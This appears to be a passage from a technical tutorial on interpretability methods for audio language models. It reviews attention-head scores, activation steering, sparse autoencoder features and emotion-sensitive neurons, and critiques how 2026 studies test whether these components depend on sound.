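Suppose a head has $a(1,1)=0.2$, $a(2,1)=1.0$, $a(1,2)=0.3$ and $a(2,2)=1.1$. Changing the sound raises the activation by 0.8 with either text, and changing the text raises it by 0.1 with either sound. So $S=0.8$, $C=0.1$ and $I=0$, and the sound share is $0.64/0.65$, or about 0.98.

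A head that is active only when sound 2 comes with text 2 has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Here $S$, $C$ and $I$ are all 0.5, which gives a sound share of one third. With text 2 in the prompt, the sound determines whether this head is active, so the share understates how much the head depends on sound in that context. Purely random activations also give a share of one third on average. The experimenter therefore has to report the interaction as well as the share, and check that both replicate on other recordings and prompts.

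The share also ignores the size of the effects. Activations of 0.002, 0.010, 0.003 and 0.011 give 0.98 too, although a head with these values barely responds to anything. The share depends on how drastic the two changes are as well. If the experimenter replaces an alarm with silence but changes only one word of the prompt, most heads will probably look input-driven. Shares are therefore comparable only between heads tested on the same inputs.

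This score is an illustration based on standard analysis of variance, not a published measure for audio models. The published scores for heads use attention weights, which researchers can record for every head at once.

### Attention mass

Glazer and colleagues measure a head's attention mass on the audio at the answer position $n$:

$$m = \sum_{j \in \text{audio}} A[n,j].$$

A head's attention mass on audio depends on the number of audio tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 40 text tokens and 50 audio tokens has a mass of 0.56. With a longer recording of 250 audio tokens, the mass rises to 0.86, although the head's attention is still evenly spread. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) compares the same passages as text and as speech. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, each token received 9.2 times as much attention when the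 passage was written, because the model spreads its attention over many more tokens when the passage is spoken.

Attention mass also depends on when in the answer it is measured. In *WnW*, Yao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied Voxtral Mini 3B as it transcribed long recordings. The first tenth of the recording received 47.9% of the attention on the audio at the first token of the answer, but only 9.8% when averaged over the whole answer. Attention mass at the start of an answer may therefore largely reflect an attention sink.

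Some scores measure whether a head attends to the right part of the audio. In *AudioKV*, a method for saving memory, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the 24 tokens a head attends to most while the model transcribes a word. The head's score is the fraction of these that fall within that word's time span, averaged over many words. The score can't reach 1 for short words. At 25 audio tokens per second, a 0.4-second word covers only 10 tokens, so the maximum is 10/24, or 0.42. More importantly, only heads that follow spoken words score highly, so the method could miss a head that responds to an alarm or to fear in a voice.

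Yao and colleagues use a similar score but multiply it by the head's sensitivity, which is the size of the gradient of the model's error with respect to the head's audio key vectors. These vectors help determine where the head attends. A head ranks highly only if it attends to the right part of the recording and the model's error depends on that head. Including sensitivity brings the score closer to measuring the head's causal effect, though a gradient can miss the effects of large changes, as it can in attribution patching.

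*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) measures how much of each head's attention goes to the audio, as a share of its total attention to the audio and the text generated so far. A classifier trained on these ratios to detect transcripts with invented content beat the best measure of the model's uncertainty on VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary recordings, for both Voxtral 3B and Qwen2-Audio. On telephone calls, the uncertainty measure did better for Qwen2-Audio. These results don't show that restoring the attention would fix the transcript, because unclear audio could both disturb the attention and lead the model to invent content.

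### Audio-specialist heads

Glazer and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to audio predicts whether the model answers correctly. On a calibration set of multiple-choice questions, they recorded each head's attention mass on the audio and correlated it with correctness, scored as 1 or 0. They selected the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, and called them audio specialists.

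The name is a little misleading. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the correlation, it can include heads that attend more to the audio when the model is wrong. A head can also have a high correlation but a low average mass.

The correlation may partly reflect the type of question. On the benchmark MMAU, which covers speech, environmental sound and music, Qwen2-Audio scored 42.0% on speech and 55.0% on environmental sound. If the speech clips are longer, they have more audio tokens, and a head's mass could correlate with correctness only because it reflects clip length. Calculating the correlation separately for each type of question, with clips of similar length, would test this.

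Glazer and colleagues computed a single listening score for each question from the selected heads, with negatively correlated heads counting negatively. The score was higher on questions where replacing the audio with silence changed the model's answer, which supports the idea that it tracks the model's use of the sound. Because this evidence is still correlational, they also intervened.

### Steering along the difference between audio and silence

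Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal state during a run. Glazer and colleagues built a new vector for each question by running the model once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. Let $h_\ell^{\text{aud}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sil}}$ be the residual stream at the answer position after layer $\ell$ in the two runs. The steering vector is

$$v = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} w_\ell\,\big(h_\ell^{\text{aud}} - h_\ell^{\text{sil}}\big),$$

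where $\mathcal{L}$ contains every layer with at least one of the 20 selected heads, and $w_\ell$ is the share of those heads that are in layer $\ell$. They added $\beta v$ to the final vector at the answer position, just before the model converts it to logits, and chose the strength $\beta$ on the calibration set.

They also tried a more targeted version, which uses only the difference in the selected heads' outputs and adds it in the layers containing those heads. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MMAU questions for Qwen2-Audio and for R1-AQA, a related model trained further on audio questions with reinforcement learning.

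| Steering | Qwen2-Audio (%) | R1-AQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.20 | 64.50 |
| Outputs of 20 random heads | 49.42 | 64.02 |
| Best single layer | 53.82 | 65.21 |
| Outputs of the 20 selected heads | 54.30 | 67.80 |
| Layers chosen through the selected heads | 57.25 | 69.40 |

(A single run on 1,000 questions can't produce 57.25%, so some figures may be averages over several runs. The gains are too large for this to matter much.)

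The comparison between selected and random heads is the best evidence that the selection found something useful. Adding the outputs of the selected heads raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while adding those of random heads raised it by 0.2.

The strongest intervention uses a vector that is the difference between whole residual streams, so it includes far more than the 20 heads. The heads determine only which layers contribute and how much, and the intervention does not act on the heads themselves.

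Glazer and colleagues also ran a control for this version, choosing the layers with 20 random heads. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on Qwen2-Audio and 2.0 on R1-AQA, compared with 8.05 and 4.90 for the selected heads. But 20 random heads from 32 layers will cover about 15 layers on average, spread throughout the model, whereas the selected heads in Qwen2-Audio covered nine layers, all between 14 and 26. The control shows that those layers work better than scattered ones, but not that finding them requires the specialist heads. Random heads drawn only from layers 14 to 26 would be a stricter control.

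Because the vector enters after the last layer, this kind of steering can only change the weight of information that has already reached the answer position. It cannot make the model attend more to the recording or process it differently. Steering tends to strengthen the sound's existing influence on the answer, whether that influence favours the right option or a wrong one. The accuracy gains suggest that it favours the right option more often on MMAU.

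Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, found that steering a model with a vector derived from sound does not necessarily increase its attention to sound. They added vectors to the residual stream of Qwen2-Audio and measured the share of attention on the audio tokens in each layer. A vector derived from the difference between audio and silence left this share largely unchanged. A second vector, derived by keeping the audio fixed and changing the instruction from "Focus on the entire audio" to "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio", raised the share, mainly in later layers.

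Lin and Lee then joined three short clips into one recording and used instructions that named one of the sounds, such as a cat. They located the sound by finding the window where steering increased attention most over the unsteered run. In Qwen2-Audio, this window covered 60.9% of the correct interval on average. When they asked the model for the start time directly, the overlap was 31.8%, barely above the 27.7% expected from a random window. Both methods received the correct duration. So steering can shift the model's attention toward the named sound even when the model's stated answer is little better than a guess.

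### Mass and selectivity

A head with a high attention mass may attend to the audio regardless of the question. An experimenter needs several questions about the same recording to find heads that move their attention to the part each question is about.

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) tested attention heads in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, and scored each head by its attention to the panel in question. They then redirected the attention of the top 100 heads to a panel of their choice. The model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they redirected random heads.

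Das applied this test to audio with recordings in which six people read different passages for about five seconds each. Let $M_{kj}$ be the share of a head's attention, at the answer position, that lands on segment $j$ when the question is about segment $k$. Das compared two scores:

$$\text{mass} = \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6} M_{kk}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{M_{kk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} M_{kj}}.$$

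Here, mass counts only attention on the segment in question, while Glazer and colleagues count attention on all the audio. The two versions rank heads similarly (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 in the three models). Selectivity divides mass by the attention on all six segments, so it measures how well a head picks out the right segment, even if it attends little to the audio overall.

Suppose three heads behave the same way for all six questions:

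| Head | Attention on all audio | Attention on the segment in question | Mass | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |

Head A ranks first by mass, although its attention never changes with the question. Heads B and C tie on selectivity, even though C places almost no attention on the recording. Gandikota and Bau chose mass to avoid ranking heads like C highly.

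Das took the top 100 heads under each score and tested whether intervening on them could steer the model to describe a chosen speaker. Before the softmax, the intervention adds a constant to the heads' attention scores for that speaker's segment and subtracts it from their scores for the other five. Each figure in the last two columns comes from 300 trials, and guessing would give 16.7%.

| Model | Heads in both top hundreds | Success with mass-ranked heads (%) | Success with selectivity-ranked heads (%) |
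|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7 | 98.3 |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7 | 90.7 |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7 | 99.0 |

Ranking heads by selectivity found better heads for steering than ranking them by mass in all three models. In Ultravox, the two rankings share only 4 selected heads, fewer than the roughly 10 expected by chance. Steering Ultravox with the mass-ranked heads usually produced a description that Das's automatic judge could not match to any speaker, rather than a description of the wrong speaker. This happened in 69.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% without steering and 1.0% with the selectivity-ranked heads.

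The mass-ranked heads in Ultravox lie about seventeen layers earlier than the other set. Disrupting a hundred early heads might damage the output whatever their scores, so the score may not explain the result. Das did not test random heads from the same early layers.

The way the score treats attention may explain a small part of the failure. When Das weighted each head's attention by the size of the head's output to the residual stream, the mass-ranked heads succeeded in 20.3% of trials, but the judge still could not place 63.3% of the descriptions.

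### Heads chosen from text alone

A head that tracks a speaker in a recording may not be specialised for sound. Das also ranked heads on a written version of the task, and steering the audio models with the top hundred succeeded on 80.8% to 95.0% of trials. Steering with one random set of a hundred heads per model, drawn from a similar range of layers, succeeded on 12.5% of trials in Qwen2-Audio, 15.0% in SALMONN and 45.0% in Ultravox.

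The top 100 heads for text and the top 100 for audio had 66 to 74 heads in common, compared with about 20 to 25 expected by chance at the same depths. In Ultravox, these are the same heads as in the text model, because its developers left the text model's weights unchanged. It is more surprising that heads with the same indices worked in Qwen2-Audio, because its text model was trained together with the audio encoder, and Das ranked the heads of a different model from the same family, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

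This suggests that the audio models reuse a general ability to find the passage a question is about. It doesn't show that being shared between text and audio is what makes a head work for steering. In Qwen2-Audio, steering with only the 66 shared heads succeeded on 97.5% of trials, but random selections of 66 from the same top hundred averaged 93.6%. In SALMONN, the random selections did better than the shared heads. Steering seems to need only most of the top hundred heads, whichever ones are chosen.

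The task also limits what we can learn about sound from these heads. The model has to describe what a speaker talks about, which depends on the spoken words, so a head could find the right segment and pass on its words without responding to the voice. Because the segments always have the same order and nearly the same positions, a head could also succeed by tracking position alone. Das found that accuracy in Ultravox was about the same for all six positions, but regards this as weak evidence against position tracking. A stronger test would vary the order of the speakers and the lengths of the segments.

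Two technical limitations could affect the rankings. The audio models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, which may alter the attention patterns. The recordings last 33.5 seconds, but the encoders accept only 30, so the models received less than a third of the last speaker's segment.

### How much random heads vary

A selected set of heads is interesting only if it does better than random sets, which can differ greatly from one another. Das drew ten random sets of 100 heads from Ultravox, excluding the selectivity-ranked heads but matching their number in each layer. The random sets had success rates from 0.7% to 66.3%, with an average of 25.0%. The selectivity-ranked heads reached 99.0%.

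With smaller sets, the choice of random heads can decide the result. Das tested the 29 heads that were in Ultravox's audio hundred but not in its text hundred, and they succeeded on 38.3% of trials. Five random sets of 29, again matched by layer, succeeded on 0.8%, 15.8%, 32.5%, 38.3% and 65.0%. Comparing the 29 heads with only the 0.8% set would have made them look special, while comparing them with only the 65.0% set would have made them look worse than random.

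The spread was much narrower in Qwen2-Audio, where five random sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3% and 15.8%. Das has no explanation for the difference. Testing more recordings gives a more precise score for one random set but doesn't show how much other sets would differ. Glazer and colleagues report a single figure for each of their random controls, so it isn't clear how much those figures would vary with other random sets.

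Steering was meant to move attention from the other speakers to the chosen one, and even a clear win over random heads doesn't show that it did. In Ultravox, at a strength that gave 98.7% success, only 17% of the attention gained by the chosen segment came from the other speakers, while about 42% came from the prompt and 41% from the attention sink. The intervention also creates attention patterns that an ordinary run would not produce. Das therefore treats the results as evidence of what the model can be made to do through these heads, which may differ from how it normally uses them.

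### Heads that matter without attending to the sound

Scores based on attention can miss heads that perform later steps in a task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) sorts heads in a vision-language model by the step they perform in a task about multi-panel images. The top 100 heads in Gandikota and Bau's published ranking included 23 of the 32 heads involved in reading the next panel, but only 4 of the 16 that relay information and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. No one seems to have made the same comparison for an audio model, but the problem should be similar, since a relay head can take its information from text positions.

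In *AHAMask* (2025), Guo, Li and colleagues make an audio model perform a task without any written instruction by switching off a fixed set of its attention heads. They choose the heads for each task by training one on-off switch per head rather than by using attention scores. During this training, they freeze the model's weights and use recordings paired with the desired answers.

Switching off 75 of SALMONN's 1,600 attention heads was enough to make it transcribe speech without a written instruction. Its word error rate on clear recordings was 2.1%, the same as with an instruction. Without an instruction, the error rate was 12.0% with no heads switched off and 21.4% with 75 random heads switched off. Switching off a different set of heads made the model identify the speaker's gender correctly 98.1% of the time.

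Guo and colleagues ranked SALMONN's attention heads by their importance for recognising emotion and switched them on in that order. In one recording, a woman cries while saying "I know, I know". With 873 heads on, the model correctly answered "Sad". With 1,430, it answered "Someone is crying", and with 1,580 it transcribed some of the words.

The recording stayed the same throughout, so the heads affected the answer. But this doesn't show that their outputs change with the sound. Each mask is the same for every recording and takes the place of an instruction, so some of the heads may help select the task without carrying information about the voice. The masks are also specific to one model. When Guo and colleagues applied the transcription mask for the base Qwen2-Audio to the instruction-tuned version, the word error rate on clear recordings was 157%, compared with 3.0% for the instruction-tuned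 version's own mask.

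## Testing neurons and sparse features for dependence on sound

The four-input test for attention heads also works for neurons, but the result is harder to interpret because a single neuron may respond to laughter, a slamming door and a word in the prompt.

### From neurons to sparse features

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it is active for several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction, often spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents laughter as (1, 0), a siren as (0, 1) and a slamming door as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is then active for both laughter and the door, two unrelated sounds.

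A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the underlying directions. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $f$ is a sparse feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. In the example, (0.7, 0.7) could represent a door, or quiet laughter together with a quiet siren. An SAE limited to one active feature will activate the door feature, which is right as long as laughter and sirens rarely occur together.

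These equations don't separate sound from text. The input $x$ is usually the residual stream at one position, where the model may already have combined the two. An SAE can make a component easier to describe, but finding out what drives it still requires controlled inputs.

### Labelling features by where they are active

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) sorts features of CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system, into text and audio features without changing any inputs. The system's half-billion-parameter language model receives a written prefix and then produces 25 speech tokens per second. The sparse autoencoders represent each vector of 896 numbers as 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active per token.

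For each feature, the researchers found the 20 positions where it was most active. They labelled the feature audio if at least 80% of these positions were speech tokens, text if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

| Layer | Text (%) | Audio (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (token embeddings) | 12.3 | 45.1 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 74.3 | 4.1 |
| 23 (last) | 83.1 | 14.3 | 2.6 |

The share of mixed features peaked at 47.3% in layer 12, which Koriagin and colleagues consider consistent with the model fusing text and speech. But 42.6% of features were already mixed in the embeddings, before any attention head had moved information between positions. A mixed label there can only mean that a feature is active on both text and speech tokens.

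The rule also doesn't adjust for how common each kind of token is. Ten seconds of speech is 250 tokens, so with a 50-token prefix, a feature active at random would usually get the audio label. The jump in text features at the last layer could have a similar cause, since Koriagin and colleagues report that their sequences at this layer were much shorter and heavily skewed towards text positions.

Next, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from its five strongest activations. It then scored how well the description fitted other examples, some from that feature and some from others. At layer 20, the AUROC was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones. AUROC is the probability that an example from the described feature scores higher than one from another feature, so 0.5 is chance. The low audio score may not mean that audio features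 are less coherent. Gemini received the exact token for a text feature but a one-second clip covering about 25 tokens for an audio feature, and it may also be worse at describing sounds than words.

A feature can be active only on speech tokens without being driven by sound, because the prefix comes first and every speech position can use information from it. Suppose the prefix asks for a British accent. An attention head could copy that instruction to the speech positions and activate a feature there. Its 20 strongest activations would all fall on speech tokens, so the rule would classify it as audio. But changing "British" to "Irish" would turn the feature off even if the speech tokens stayed the same.

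This would be easy to check, because Koriagin and colleagues fed the model speech tokens from existing recordings when they collected activations. They could have kept those tokens and changed the prefix, or kept the prefix and changed the tokens. They instead tested the features' effects. Strengthening one feature raised the probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791, and strengthening another cut the duration of voiced speech from 3.96 to 2.75 seconds. These results show that the features influence the speech the model produces, but not what activates them in an ordinary run.

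### Naming features from recordings

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity because it studies encoders that receive no text. The study trained SAEs with 6,144 features on every layer of two speech encoders, HuBERT-base and the encoder of Whisper-small. Any change in a feature must come from the recording, but it is not yet clear which property of the recording matters.

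The researchers searched for single features that detected labelled sounds, and found one in HuBERT that detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They also averaged the spectrograms around each feature's strongest activations, which helped identify one HuBERT feature for the start of speech and another for the end. Finally, they joined the frames where a feature was active into two-second clips, used a captioning model to describe the clips, and used GPT-4o mini to summarise the captions. This produced names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", but a feature for the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking" because the captioning model was trained mostly on music and environmental sounds.

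The researchers gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They counted a frame as correct if any active feature had the label of the true phoneme, and reported that 92% of frames were correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This part of the validation is lenient because dozens of features can be active at once.

Removing features is a stronger test. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter "A" from the activations, and more than 27% before other vowels became unrecognisable. The information about "A" is therefore partly separate from the information about other vowels, but spread over hundreds of features, so a single feature named "A" would be a small part of how the encoder represents the letter.

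When the SAE is retrained from a different random start, the share of features that reappear also depends on the layer. For HuBERT on read speech, about 7% of features had a close match in layer 1 and 70% in layer 10. An early-layer feature that has been given a name may therefore not appear in another training run.

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, applied SAEs to the audio language model Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. To choose the clips that best represent a feature, they multiplied its average activation over a clip by its coverage, the share of tokens on which it is active. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one token out of ten, its average is 1 and its coverage is 0.1, so the clip scores 0.1. An activation of 1 on all ten tokens gives the same average but a score of 1. This favours sustained sounds over brief spikes, so it suits rain better than a door slam.

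For each feature, the method then uses CLAP, a model that places sounds and descriptions in a common space, to compare the four highest-scoring clips with the four lowest. It keeps the 5,000 features whose top clips are most alike relative to their bottom clips. An audio language model captions the top clips, and Llama 3 70B names what the captions have in common. Experts who listened to the clips for 50 features rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names the same procedure gave to raw neurons.

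Faisal and colleagues also steered the model by changing the value of a named feature. This switched the model's answer from neutral to happy in 75% of cases and from happy to angry in 47%. Steering raw neurons made the same switches in 13% and 4% of cases. The paper does not report a comparison with randomly chosen sparse features, which would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right features.

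The ratings show that the names fit the clips, and the steering shows that the features can change the answer, but neither isolates an acoustic cause. Four clips of angry people may share a loud voice, a harsh voice, or angry words, and a captioner given the whole clip cannot identify which of these activated the feature. Faisal and colleagues point out that "I'm fine" means different things in a cheerful and an angry voice, but they do not test whether any of their features distinguishes two such recordings.

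### Emotion-sensitive neurons

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for ordinary neurons that respond more to one emotion than to others in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They ran each model on emotional speech and used only the clips it labelled correctly. For every neuron, they calculated a firing rate per emotion, the share of token positions where the neuron's gate (the part that controls how much it contributes) is positive.

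They then compared four ways of using these rates to select neurons. The table shows each method applied to three imaginary neurons for anger, one of five emotions.

| Selector | What it measures | A fires at 90% for anger, 89% for the others | B fires at 30% for anger, 10% for the others | C fires at 0.2% for anger, 0% for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | Firing rate for anger | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
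| LAPE | Entropy of the rates (lower is more selective) | 1.61 | 1.48 | 0 |
| MAD | Distance from the neuron's mean rate | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| ConAct | Gap between the highest and second-highest rates | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

LAP ranks neuron A first, although A is almost always active. LAPE's top neuron is C, which is almost never active. MAD and ConAct both rank neuron B first, and B seems the most sensible candidate.

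The experiments support this intuition. Zhao and colleagues selected 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion and either set their gates to zero or amplified them. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across three collections of emotional speech for neurons selected by ConAct.

| Model | Zeroed: same emotion | Zeroed: other emotions | Amplified: same emotion | Amplified: other emotions |
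|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.50 | +1.75 | +2.73 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.65 | +0.44 | +1.94 | −0.39 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.63 | +0.70 | +3.35 | −0.72 |

MAD gave similar results, and zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less. In Audio Flamingo 3, zeroing the neurons chosen by LAP lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, as one would expect if many of those neurons are general-purpose, like A.

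These neurons clearly affect the answers, but the changes on other emotions suggest that they partly control how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If zeroing the anger neurons makes the model less likely to answer "anger", accuracy will fall on angry clips and rise slightly on the rest, where "anger" was always wrong. Amplifying them will do the opposite. Both patterns appear in the table, and both could occur even if the neurons detected nothing in the voice.

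The selection does not separate voice from words either. The recordings include television dialogue and podcasts, in which angry people tend to say angry things, so a neuron that responded to the words rather than the voice would also have a high firing rate for anger.

Some neurons that look like detectors of an angry voice may represent anger however it reaches the model, even in a picture. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected neurons for each emotion separately from speech and from images of faces in Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. The speech and face selections overlapped more when the emotion was the same than when it was different. Intervening on the neurons found from faces also affected recognition of the matching emotion in speech, and vice versa.

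### Neurons shared by sound and text

In October 2026, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to a property both in a recording and in a written description of it. For anger, they ran the model once on angry recordings with a question about the speaker's emotion, and once on sentences such as "The speaker feels angry" without any audio. They averaged each neuron's activation over the audio positions in the runs with recordings and over the description in the others. They then calculated how distinctive each neuron was for a label $c$ (here, anger):

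$$s^m(c) = \mu^m(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c}\mu^m(c').$$

Here $m$ is either audio or text, $\mu^m(c)$ is the neuron's average activation for label $c$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all labels, such as the five emotions. Subtracting the average for the other labels removes neurons that are active for every label. The cross-modal concept neurons for anger are those that rank among the $k$ most distinctive in both audio and text, where $k$ was 100 or 200 in the overlap measurements.

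This overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the table, the first figure is the overlap for matching labels, such as an angry voice and written anger, and the second is the overlap for mismatched labels, such as an angry voice and written happiness.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 0.245 / 0.093 | 0.094 / 0.075 | 0.264 / 0.100 |
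| Emotion | 0.174 / 0.113 | 0.121 / 0.074 | 0.202 / 0.115 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.144 / 0.070 | 0.127 / 0.046 | 0.098 / 0.072 |
| Spoken language | 0.177 / 0.089 | 0.125 / 0.087 | 0.216 / 0.090 |

Random sets would overlap by about 0.0001 or 0.0002, so all of these figures are far above chance. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, an overlap of 0.174 means about 30 of the 100 neurons in each set are shared. But sets for mismatched emotions share about 20, so much of the overlap is not specific to the emotion. Those neurons might respond to emotional content in general. The difference between matching and mismatched labels was statistically significant for animals, emotion and language in all three models. Gender has too few labels for the same test.

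Lin and colleagues then steered the shared neurons while the model processed a recording with a different label. They shifted the neurons' activations by a multiple of the difference between those for two written descriptions, so the shift used no information from any recording. This produced the target answer significantly more often than shifting random neurons for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. At the strongest setting, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% without steering and at most 45% with random neurons. High activation in these neurons can therefore lead to an answer about a voice when the clip contains no voice.

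The researchers also zeroed increasing numbers of the shared neurons for one attribute to test whether the model would stop recognising that attribute before the others. It did in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attribute, although the result for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 held in only 39% of resamples of the test data. The two exceptions were animals and language in DeSTA2.5-Audio. That model also receives a transcript, which reveals the spoken language but almost never the animal, so the transcript can explain only the language result.

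In Qwen2.5-Omni, replacing the emotion labels with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", selected largely the same neurons, so these neurons do not merely track particular words. Zeroing neurons only at the audio positions still impaired emotion first but required about eight times as many, which suggests that some of the original effect arose at text positions.

### What a shared neuron means for a text-to-sound scale

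A scale that runs from text to sound can't show whether a neuron that responds to both represents a single property. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 when the voice becomes angry and by 1 when a written note says that the speaker is angry, and the two effects add. Its sound share, as defined for attention heads, is 0.5. A neuron whose activation rises by 1 for a siren and by 1 for a comma also scores 0.5, even though it responds to two unrelated things rather than one property in two forms. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to check whether the sound and the text that activate the neuron express the same property.

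Neurons with middling scores can still be important for recognising sound. Zeroing the shared neurons did about as much damage as zeroing the same number of the most audio-specific neurons, even though between 37% and 74% of the shared neurons ranked below all of the audio-specific ones. Keeping only the components at the sound end of the scale would therefore miss many that the model relies on to recognise sound.

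### Testing an "angry voice" feature

Suppose an SAE finds a feature whose strongest activations all come from recordings of angry people, and a captioning model names it "angry voice". The feature might detect the acoustic qualities of an angry voice, but it might also respond to loudness, angry words, or the concept of anger.

A test for dependence on sound must keep the words the same while varying the voice. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested models on sentences spoken in seven styles. The speech model Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven, including whispering and laughing. On such a sentence, a feature that was active whenever Chroma answered "angry" would look like an angry-voice feature, even if it responded only to the words.

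The closest published test of a feature comes from a text-to-speech model, IndexTTS2. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated pairs with the same text and speaker but a different emotional reference recording. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in the angry version than in the neutral one. The top six anger features all scored 1, meaning each was active in every angry sample and in no neutral one.

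Comparing angry and neutral recordings of the same words rules out the words as the cause, but not loudness or pitch, since angry speech usually differs from neutral speech in both. Steering one emotion-related feature in the same model raised the pitch by 23 Hz and increased the loudness. In audio language models, Peng and Nuchged found emotion features whose activity followed loudness. An angry–neutral pair therefore needs a third recording that is as loud as the angry one but not angry, such as a cheerful shout.

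The other half of the test uses written descriptions. The table lists the activations each explanation predicts, with "The meeting starts at nine" as the neutral sentence.

| Input | Loudness | Angry voice | Angry words | Concept of anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence, calm voice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral sentence, angry voice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral sentence, cheerful shout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
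| "I've had enough of you", calm voice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral sentence, calm voice, note: "The speaker is furious" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A feature that is active only in the second row is an acoustic detector of anger. A feature that represents the concept of anger is active there too, but also when anger appears only in words. A real feature will probably give intermediate values, and it should pass this test on many sentences and speakers before anyone names it.

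The note uses "furious" rather than "angry" because some features respond to spelling. One text feature in CosyVoice3 activates on the letters "ang" in "hanging" as well as in "angry" and "anger". A second note, "The picture is hanging on the wall", would reveal a feature like this.

The result also depends on where the experimenter measures the activation. If the note came after the recording, a feature for the concept of anger would seem to respond only to sound when measured at the audio positions. Measuring at the note and the answer position as well would reveal its response to the text.

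## Acoustic information that is present but unused

A model can internally represent the anger in a speaker's voice and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. Researchers study this gap by comparing what they can read from the model's internal states with its answers.

### Reading a state with probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. For an internal vector $h$, it computes

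$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, not the model. If it succeeds on new speakers, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained encoder, because even a random network passes on simple properties of the sound. Peng and Nuchged trained probes to classify four emotions from the output of audio encoders with random weights. The probes were typically right 38–60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore judge a trained encoder by how far it beats a random one.

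The logit lens needs no training, because it reuses the model's own output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_{\ell,i}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,i})\big).$$

The result shows which words would be most probable if the model stopped at layer $\ell$. Readings from early layers are noisy because later layers have yet to transform the vector.

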